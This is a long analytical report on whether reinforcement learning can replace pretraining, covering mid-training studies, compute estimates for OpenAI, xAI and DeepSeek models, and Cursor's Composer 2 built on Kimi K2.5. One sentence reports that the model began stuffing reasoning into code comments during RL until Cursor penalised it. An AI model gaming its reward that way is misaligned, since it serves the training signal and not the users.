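This suggests that RL could continue in rounds, because as a model improves, problems that were once too hard come within reach and can serve as the next training set. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that ordering problems by difficulty can take a model beyond its base. If this worked indefinitely, it would strongly support replacing pretraining with later training, but the experiments by Zhang and colleagues cover only one round.

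A second experiment in the same study shows more directly what pretraining contributes. The researchers changed the setting of the problems, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, and varied how often the new setting appeared in pretraining, where it was used only in the simplest problems, those with two operations. When it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL could not teach the model to solve problems in the new setting, even though half of the RL problems used it. At 1%, the model learned through RL to solve problems in the new setting with up to 20 operations.

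On this evidence, a base model needs some exposure to the basic elements of a subject, but not to difficult examples. That makes broad pretraining valuable, because nobody knows in advance which subjects later training will need. Still, 1% of this corpus is only 100 million tokens, so a developer who discovers a gap could presumably fill it with mid-training instead of a new pretraining run.

### The dispute in 2026

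Work from 2026 counts gains and losses separately instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts become solvable, but as training continues, the model stops solving more and more of the problems the base model could solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved could lower pass@256. A problem may still be solvable after eight failures, and later attempts presumably succeeded often enough for the model to learn something.

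*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes protecting problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and finds that most of the benefit comes from keeping the model able to solve them. It recommends that developers report how many problems a model can no longer solve, along with its final score. The count would also help safety reviewers, since a model's score on a single attempt can rise while its best result over hundreds of attempts gets worse, or the reverse.

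Two other papers examined models' internal representations. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that these hardly change during RL, and that a model mostly improves on easy problems by using features it already has. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems the model solves, but it then fails on some easy ones it used to solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is more sceptical, concluding that RL changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents errors in arithmetic.

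RL can therefore take a model beyond its base, but ordinary RL mostly makes existing abilities reliable. That reliability is still very valuable. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useless to most people, and the rise from 10% to 28% on a single attempt is the part they would notice. But the finding is discouraging for the strong claim, because if most of the gain comes from abilities already in the base, each round of RL leaves less for the next to bring out.

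### Whether mid-training has to come first

Mid-training can add abilities before RL begins. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) mid-trained seven base models, with 3 to 24 billion weights, on about 27 billion tokens each. That is about half a percent of the amount of data used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. The mixture combined ordinary web text with mathematics, code, science and conversations. They then applied RL to all seven mid-trained models and, for comparison, directly to four of the base models.

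The table gives the average score over mathematics, code and science for the best combination of training data for each model.

| Model | Base model | After mid-training | After mid-training and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

RL was much less effective without mid-training. Granite's final scores were about 37 points lower in mathematics, 14 lower in code and 5 lower in science. Llama and Mistral stayed near zero on AIME throughout RL and got worse at science. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME without mid-training, perhaps because its pretraining data contained more mathematics. "Base model" is therefore a loose term, since two base models of the same size can respond very differently to the same RL.

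These comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat. The mid-trained models received more training in total, and the final column reports the best checkpoint from each RL run, which favours RL. The base models also scored low partly because they failed to answer in the expected form. Mistral 7B solved 1.7% of a standard set of mathematics problems before mid-training and 70.7% afterwards, and the 27 billion tokens of mid-training are unlikely to have taught it nearly all of that mathematics.

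Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by dividing a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. Combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Spending most of the compute on mid-training and a little on RL worked best for problems slightly beyond the pretraining range, while heavier RL worked better for the longest ones. *Train Separately, Merge Together*, the BAR study, similarly found that retraining without mid-training lowered code performance by 16 points.

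The choice of mid-training data affected the results more than the choice of RL data. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite with and without science data, then in both cases ran RL only on mathematics and code problems. After RL, the model scored 52.9 on a test of graduate-level science with the science data and 35.5 without it. Changing the RL data usually shifted the overall average by less than two points. However, the science scores may overstate how much science the models learned. The test is multiple choice with four options, and most of the base models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Runwal and colleagues also attribute some of the science gains in a related experiment to practice with varied question formats.

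They also argue that RL expands what a model can solve. Granite had failed some coding problems on all 16 attempts before RL, and its success rate on them rose steadily during training. This is weaker evidence than pass@256, because a model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time, and because these problems were in the training set.

Mid-training used short documents, and Granite's score on a test of finding information in texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5. The best repair was to blend 15% of the base model's weights with 85% of the mid-trained model's and then briefly train the result on long documents, which raised the score to 42.2.

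For a 3-billion-parameter model, 10 billion tokens of mid-training raised the mathematics average from 26.3 to 40.2, and tripling the amount added only 2.2 points. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes 1.15 trillion tokens of mid-training, about 40 times as much as Runwal and colleagues used. About half of the reasoning data consists of solutions that Solar Open's developers generated with other companies' open models. Mid-training of this kind is partly distillation, so a company that uses it to avoid a pretraining run still benefits from the runs that produced those models.

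### When a small adapter is enough

Runwal and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the weights. Mid-training changed more than 90% of Granite's weights by at least 1%, while RL changed only about 4% of them by that much, and RL's total movement was 580 times smaller. RL on the base model without mid-training moved the weights about as far as RL after mid-training, but achieved much less. Mid-training apparently prepares the model so that a small adjustment is enough.

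If RL needs so little change, a LoRA adapter should have room for it. John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this with Llama and Qwen models in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). In RL on mathematics problems, adapters matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest size. They attribute this to how little information RL gives a model, roughly one bit per attempt for right or wrong. In one run, 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has nearly 3 million adjustable parameters, more than enough to store them.

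Supervised fine-tuning supplies much more information because the model learns from every token of an example answer. LoRA still matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but it learned more slowly once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. It also tolerated large batches less well. It worked best with adapters on every layer, including the feedforward parts. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even with the same number of added weights.

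These findings help explain the less favourable result for LoRA in Biderman, Portes and colleagues' *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024). They trained Llama 2 on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematics, which is closer to mid-training. LoRA at common sizes learned much less than full fine-tuning, though it preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Adapters can therefore replace full fine-tuning with fewer resources in the stages that change a model least, but they are a poor replacement in the stage that prepares a base model for a new skill.

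### Overtrained bases and new facts

A longer pretraining run doesn't always produce a better starting point for fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early Ai2 model with about a billion weights, in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). After the same instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% lower on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, including random ones, so fine-tuning damages more of what it has learned.

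This could matter for companies that plan to tune one base model for years. However, OLMo-1B was trained on more than 2,000 tokens per weight, compared with about 170 for the larger Olmo 3 model. A large model would need far more text than developers have used so far to reach OLMo-1B's ratio, and it is unclear whether the problem depends on that ratio or on something else.

Fine-tuning adds skills more easily than facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts it couldn't already recall. The model learned these facts more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had previously recalled. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge from pretraining. This fits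 DeepSeek's large gain in factual knowledge from a new and bigger base model. A search tool can fill many of the gaps at much lower cost, though it won't help a model notice connections between facts it doesn't look up.

### From small models to frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments have between 100 million and 32 billion weights, and their RL tasks have short, checkable answers. The leading companies also train models to use tools and work through long tasks, where the models can see the results of their actions and try something else. Yue and colleagues name this as one way RL might get past the limits they found. Larger base models probably also succeed occasionally at a wider range of problems, which would give RL more successes to reinforce. Small-model studies are therefore better evidence about how the training stages interact than about where a frontier model would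 stop improving.

The best public measurements of how far RL can go come from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments and found that scores on held-out problems follow an S-shaped curve:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model's score starts at 30, its ceiling is 60, M is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The score reaches 45 after 10,000 GPU-hours and about 57 after 100,000. Another 900,000 GPU-hours raise it by less than three points, to 59.7.

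Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the early part of a run and correctly predicted its score at 100,000 GPU-hours. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling on the score, while many others only let the model approach that ceiling faster. One would expect this pattern from Ord's argument about fast improvement loops, with a limit that more rounds of tuning can't pass.

A better base model did raise the score that RL could reach. A large mixture-of-experts model needed a sixth of the RL compute to pass the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it was heading for a much higher limit. The two models differed in size, design and pretraining data, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference, but all three were fixed before RL began.

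## Industry records: training compute and release dates since 2025

For several years, OpenAI trained each new whole-numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. It was better than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but probably took less compute to train. To people who expect fine-tuning to replace large pretraining runs, this looked like the change they had predicted.

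### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) is the main public analysis, but its conclusion is an inference because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Epoch AI has since estimated GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but labels that estimate speculative. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

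Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for training models to reason made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold and still get the same performance. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, a model of equal quality would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training, for a total of $22 million instead of $202 million. These dollar figures are illustrative, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost a little less than $500 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

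OpenAI could have applied the same post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 and presumably got something better than GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't have time. Post-training needs many experiments and a lot of specially made data, and each experiment takes longer on a larger model because it generates its attempts at each problem more slowly. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

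On this account, OpenAI chose a smaller model because it was in a hurry, and larger models may still have been worth making. Redwood Research suspected that GPT-4.5 had received little effective RL. If so, its disappointing reception is weak evidence of what a very large base model can do after full post-training.

The estimate also doesn't show whether GPT-5 reused an old base model. OpenAI could have pretrained a new, smaller base or tuned one it already had, and either option would have used less compute than GPT-4.5.

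### A large RL run is also a large training run

Post-training appeared to need little compute in 2024 because developers were doing so little of it. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. The table starts post-training at 1 unit of compute and holds pretraining constant at 100.

| Months | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
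| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 4 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The first tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total, but the third makes the total 5.5 times as large. A developer that kept one base model and put all its new compute into RL would therefore soon be doing bigger training runs. For this reason, Epoch AI wrote in September 2025 that post-training couldn't keep growing so fast for much more than a year. It forecast that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

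Some RL runs may already have been very large by then. OpenAI said it used ten times as much RL compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1. Redwood Research guessed that o3's RL took about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, and thought companies already had enough chips for an RL run about 30 times larger than o3's. By these estimates, such a run would use about 30 times the compute of GPT-4's pretraining without producing a new base model.

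xAI's Grok 4 may be an example. Many outside observers believe that xAI made it by applying far more RL to the base model of Grok 3, which xAI implied but did not quite confirm. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, though this estimate is speculative too. If the observers are right, xAI reused a base model and still carried out one of the largest training efforts of 2025.

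Large RL runs can also take a long time, and Redwood Research notes that each update could take longer as tasks get longer. But a developer can release a checkpoint partway through an RL run, as Ai2 did when it published Olmo 3 and then continued the same run to make Olmo 3.1. A checkpoint from partway through pretraining is much less useful to customers. A move from pretraining to RL could therefore produce more releases even if total training time stayed the same.

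### New base models in 2026

The clearest evidence that a leading American company has trained a new base model is for GPT-5.5. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that a forthcoming model codenamed Spud was a new base model, produced by a new pretraining run and about two years of research (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified Spud as GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April.

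Two other accounts suggest that OpenAI had gone a long time without a full pretraining run. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* makes the claim in its title but doesn't attribute it to anyone. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed model since GPT-4o in May 2024. The two accounts are compatible if GPT-4.5 doesn't count as widely deployed. If they are right, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 came from base models that were older, smaller, or only partly retrained.

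The dates leave some doubt about whether GPT-5.5 is Spud. Press reports in late March said that Spud had recently finished pretraining, which would leave about a month for RL, the rest of post-training and safety testing before GPT-5.5 came out. Some observers concluded that GPT-5.5 must be a different model. However, its price supports a larger base model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4.

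OpenAI evidently planned to use the new base more than once. Kantrowitz (2026), in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*, reports that Brockman described GPT-5.5 as "a beginning point" for a series of models. Before the launch, Brockman had also said that the first release would be an early version, with more of every kind of training to follow. These statements support only a weak claim that reuse is a company strategy.

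GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this was its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details when asked whether it came from a new pretraining run.

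The other evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that Astra has a new base. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to bets on pretraining as well as on RL and alignment. OpenAI's safety report on Astra describes changes to the mix of pretraining data, which would make little sense if the company had done no new pretraining. But some of that work could have gone into Spud, and Astra could have added a much larger RL run on the same base. The public summary of training data that OpenAI prepared under EU law puts Astra's text in the form's highest bracket, more than 10 trillion tokens, but an older base could fall in that bracket too.

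Epoch AI's forecast looks correct. If Astra was OpenAI's largest run, it used more compute than GPT-4.5, whether the increase came from pretraining or RL. A new base model also came out eight months after GPT-5, sooner than the forecast required.

Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for the preview version of Claude Mythos, five times as much as for Claude Opus 4.7. The price suggests a much larger base model, but a company can also charge more because a model is scarce or unusually capable. Google's Gemini 4 has a new whole version number, which is even weaker evidence of a new base model, since GPT-5 also had a new whole number. DeepSeek V4 is the best-documented new base model of 2026, because the company published how many tokens it used for pretraining.

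### What release dates can show

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index, and in 2026 it published a history of which model had led the index at each point. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. That was the first of 17 changes of leader through June 2026. After GPT-4, the median lead was about seven weeks, and the longest, held by o1, was 98 days.

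The lead can change every seven weeks without any reuse, even though that is much shorter than the three months that Epoch AI uses as an illustrative length for a large training run. If four companies each need six months to train a model from scratch, and their releases are evenly spaced, a new model comes out every six or seven weeks. The lead changes with each release if each model is better than the last. One company could also train several base models in parallel.

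Some of the 17 changes in the lead were tiny. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5, although the uncertainty range for each score spans nine or ten points. GPT-5 Pro appears to be a version of GPT-5 that does more computation for each answer, so this change may have required little extra training. Epoch AI says several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant differences.

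OpenAI's own releases are more suggestive. GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 came out at intervals of 28 to 98 days, and two of the five intervals were only four weeks. OpenAI models took the lead five times between August 2025 and March 2026, judging by scores in Epoch AI's data. If GPT-5.5 was the first fully retrained base since GPT-4.5, OpenAI took those leads without a new, fully retrained base. However, some observers infer from prices and hardware that GPT-5.2 to 5.4 used a larger base than GPT-5 and 5.1. The release dates fit both accounts. They also depend on things unrelated to training methods, such as a rival's launch or, in 2026, OpenAI's decisions to pause training.

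DeepSeek's series is easier to interpret because the company has described how it made each model. It made R1, V3.1 and V3.2 by further training the V3 base, while V4 has a new base. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for each version, including the pretraining of its base.

| Version | Release | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.3 | 137.1 |
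| R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.0 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.8 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.6 |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 9.6 points higher than V3 with only 27% more total compute. R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, had already achieved roughly half of that gain. V4-Pro used 2.3 times as much compute as V3.2 and scored 3.1 points higher. Given the wide uncertainty ranges, V4-Pro's gain could be much larger or close to zero. DeepSeek had also had far less time to tune the new base model than the old one.

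DeepSeek's V3 models are some of the best evidence so far for the strong claim. When the updated V3 came out, it was 5.7 points behind the leading model, o1. Nine months later, V3.2 was 6.8 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek had used one base model to almost keep pace with companies that had much more compute. But it never led, and its next step was another large pretraining run. The resulting model, V4-Pro, was 11.6 points behind the leader, a wider gap than V3.2's, so a new base evidently doesn't guarantee catching up. That leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, had come out only the day before, however.

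### Why very large pretraining runs were rare in 2025

Even two and a half years after GPT-4's release, few leading models had used much more compute than it did. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times as much, while compute for the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. It attributes this to cheaper gains from post-training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, similarly wrote that pretraining was only on hold until the returns to reasoning fell to a more normal level, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports.

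Another explanation is that very large models were too expensive to run. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes on the model, lists its launch price as 15 times that of GPT-4o for input and 10 times for output. A server with eight chips can't run a model of that size efficiently, because the weights and each user's working data have to fit in the chips' memory. The same memory limit also slows RL, which spends most of its compute on generating attempts.

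Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems connect 72 chips closely enough to work as one large server. OpenAI says it designed GPT-5.5 for these systems, trained it on them, and can run it as fast per token as GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's larger base model therefore arrived at about the same time as hardware that could serve it. Epoch AI doubts that serving costs mattered so much, because OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a smaller and cheaper one. Distillation would have made serving users cheaper, but it would not have sped up the slow RL needed to turn the large model into a good teacher.

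Companies may also have been short of chips. If OpenAI had continued its old pattern, it would have used about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimates that this would have tied up at least 200,000 GPUs for three months, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. The article in Transformer relies on You's estimates, and its author also copy-edited the Epoch AI analysis, so the two sources are not independent.

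The company also needs those chips for other work. One estimate is that 44% of its compute went to running models for users, which would leave 280,000 GPUs for research and training. A 10^27 run would take at least 200,000 of these, leaving at most 80,000 for experiments. Those experiments make the large run worth doing because they show which training methods work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a company should be sure of its algorithms before it commits to such a run.

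Final training runs usually take up a small share of a company's compute. Denain and Wu estimated that they made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. If 44% of all compute is used to serve users and final runs take 9.6% of the rest, they account for about 5% of the total. A run that used 200,000 of 500,000 GPUs for three months would take 10% of the year's compute, about twice the usual share, though this comparison mixes estimates from different years and compares spending with chip counts. A company could fit such a run into its yearly compute, but would have to almost stop its other research for those three months.

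These estimates show how much compute goes to experiments and final runs, but not how either divides between pretraining and RL. Epoch AI's ratio of 100 to 1 describes final runs from before reasoning models, and it could be very different now. RL experiments may use a large part of the research budget even when the final RL run is small.

A shortage of chips can explain why companies didn't go far beyond GPT-4.5 in 2025, but not why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already found enough chips to train GPT-4.5. The lower cost of gains from RL and the difficulty of running large models are better explanations. They also reinforce each other, since a smaller model is quicker to experiment on and cheaper to offer to the public.

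A more pessimistic view is that pretraining had stopped yielding worthwhile gains. Grok 4 is the usual example, because it used so much compute but wasn't clearly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" a result with money, and that good algorithms are harder to get. But if Grok 4 did reuse Grok 3's base, its disappointing results are stronger evidence about very large RL runs than about pretraining.

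Fast progress in algorithms is another reason to avoid long runs, because a developer that starts a six-month run can't easily include methods that researchers discover in the third month. Redwood Research expected companies to shorten their runs for this reason. That would favour frequent tuning over rare pretraining runs, but it would also discourage very long RL runs.

Several of these obstacles had eased by 2026. RL runs had grown, NVL72 systems were available, and new data centres had opened. *GPT 6*, a timeline of public statements, quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in March that, at its first site in Abilene, Texas, the company was training what he thought would be the best model in the world. You's forecast had been that no run would reach 10^27 before 2027. If each of Astra's 100,000 chips did twice the work of each chip in You's estimate, three months would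 have been enough for a run of that size, but OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took.

The obstacles to large pretraining runs eased at about the same time, so the return of those runs doesn't show which obstacle had mattered most. If it was the hardware for running big models, there could be another lull. Some analysts expect the largest models that companies could pretrain with 2026 chips to be too big to run on Nvidia's systems until about 2028 or 2029. Companies with access to Google's chips might be able to run such models sooner, while the others would have a reason to keep tuning smaller base models.

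## Case reports: products assembled from existing models

In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a model that writes and edits software inside its code editor. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5 rather than pretraining its own model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had released Kimi K2.5 as an open model in January, less than three months earlier. Composer 2 scored close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tests. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), it cost $0.50 per million input tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-5.4.

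### How Cursor made Composer 2

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team compared three open base models on three tests of its own. Kimi K2.5 correctly answered 83.2% of coding questions that earlier Composer models had needed to look up, compared with 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. But DeepSeek V3.2 was the best of the three at reconstructing a file after many edits and at predicting the text of Cursor's private codebase, where Kimi's total loss was about 18% higher. Cursor chose Kimi because it was strong overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The team ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those drastically.

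Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor first mid-trained it on a large corpus of mostly code, using most of the compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens. Cursor then extended the length to 256,000 tokens in a shorter phase and did a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks.

The RL stage took place in simulated Cursor sessions. For each problem, the model made several attempts, each in its own virtual machine with a full set of programming tools, and training favoured the better ones. Cursor ran a copy of its product's servers so that the tools would behave as they do for customers. Besides rewarding correct code, Cursor penalised the model for leaving its own to-do items unfinished and for taking too many steps on easy requests. When the model began to write long passages of reasoning into code comments,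 Cursor added another reward to discourage this.

After each training step, Cursor sent the changed weights to the chips that generate the attempts, spread across the United States and Europe. The compressed changes took up a few gigabytes, whereas the whole model would need about a terabyte at one byte per weight. Runwal and colleagues similarly found that RL changes weights very little. A company can therefore run RL on scattered chips connected through ordinary cloud storage, while conventional pretraining needs chips that can exchange far more data after every update.

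### Does better mid-training lead to better RL?

Cursor tested how mid-training affects RL on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. It gave three copies small, medium and large amounts of mid-training, fine-tuned each on the same small dataset, and then trained all three with identical RL. The copies with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after a fixed number of RL steps. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush summarises the finding as better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent".

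The claim uses the word "reliably", but it is based on only three checkpoints of one model. The reward was also measured after a fixed number of steps, which doesn't show whether mid-training raised the limit of what RL could achieve or only helped the model approach it faster. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve in which these are separate quantities. Still, the result agrees with Runwal and colleagues, who found large benefits from mid-training across several models.

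Cursor's choice of base model suggests that the relationship holds better within one model than between models. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest loss on Cursor's codebase, but Cursor chose Kimi. Nobody outside the company knows whether the same recipe would have worked better on DeepSeek's base.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also bears on the dispute about whether RL adds abilities. Over the RL run, the model's average score rose, as did its best score over several attempts at each task. Cursor concludes that RL increased the range of problems the model could solve. This is encouraging for reuse, especially because the tasks were long and realistic. Cursor also never trained on the same problem twice, unlike Yue and colleagues, who reused theirs many times. But a model's best score over a few attempts can rise just because it has become more reliable, so the result would be stronger evidence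 if it held at the tens or hundreds of attempts where Yue and colleagues saw base models overtake RL-trained ones.

### Composer 2 against its base and its rivals

The scores in the table come from Cursor's own tests, except for Claude Opus 4.6's 58.0 on Terminal-Bench, which Cursor took from the benchmark's official leaderboard. The figures in brackets are scores that other developers reported for their own models. CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix problems in public code, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether it can complete tasks through the command line.

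| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

Composer 2 improved on Composer 1.5 by 17.1, 7.8 and 13.8 points. Cursor says version 1.5 scaled up RL more than twentyfold and version 2 added mid-training. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mid-training, because the RL tasks and probably the base model changed too.

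Comparing Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 is more informative, since Composer 2 is Kimi K2.5 with further training. In Cursor's tests, Composer 2 led by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The largest gain came on the test closest to Composer 2's training, with tools that it, unlike Kimi K2.5, had been trained to use. Using Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 reduces the SWE-bench Multilingual gain to 0.7 points.

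CursorBench may nevertheless be the better guide for Cursor's customers. Its tasks require a median of 181 changed lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 for two versions of SWE-bench, and their instructions are much shorter and vaguer. The Decoder quotes Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, as saying that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes". That degree of specialisation suits a company that sells one product. Composer 2 is good evidence that further training can bring an open model close to the leaders in one profitable field, but it doesn't show that the same approach would produce a leading general model.

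### The unnamed base model

Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. On launch day, a user called Fynn noticed that the editor was sending requests to a model named "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". *Cursor admits Composer 2 based on Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5* (Çelebi, 2026) reproduces Fynn's post and Cursor's replies. Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. In a friendly statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had access to the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

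If the "0317" in the name is a date, Cursor released a checkpoint that was about two days old. This is a guess, since the number could refer to the start of a run or to something else. But Cursor could have picked and shipped a checkpoint quickly, because it was already running its product tests on checkpoints throughout training. The extra tests listed in the technical report cover matters such as ambiguous requests, unwanted edits and interruptions. They measure how pleasant and useful the model is, and a reviewer concerned about misuse would need different tests.

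Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, defended the model by pointing to the company's own training, writing that only about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base". The Decoder reported this as a quarter of the pretraining, and Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* as a quarter of total training compute. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) stayed closer to his wording, referring to the compute behind the final model.

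Judging by his wording and some simple arithmetic, he probably meant a quarter of the total compute, including RL. If the base accounted for only a quarter of the pretraining, Cursor's mid-training alone would have used three times as much compute as Moonshot's whole pretraining. Because the model is the same size in both cases, Cursor would have needed roughly three times as much text, nearly all of it code. It is much more plausible that RL took up a large part of the other three quarters.

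Moonshot describes about 30 trillion tokens of pretraining for Kimi K2 and K2.5 together. At six FLOP per active weight per token, that is about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. On this reading of the claim, Composer 2 would have taken roughly 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro and about a third of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Cursor would have skipped the pretraining run but used three times as much compute on the training that followed.

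The claim is hard to check because the technical report gives no compute total for either stage. Robinson also didn't say whether he was counting FLOP, GPU-hours or money, and RL's share looks much larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP. He had a reason to choose a flattering measure because he was responding to people who had called the model just Kimi with some RL. The share also matters legally, because EU guidance treats modified models differently depending on how much compute the modification used.

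### Composer 2.5 and the move away from Kimi

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, 60 days after Composer 2. This time, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named the base, the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai (2026), reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute, although the text of Cursor's announcement doesn't give this figure. If both shares are right and use the same measure, Cursor's training rose from 3 times the compute of the base to 5.7 times.

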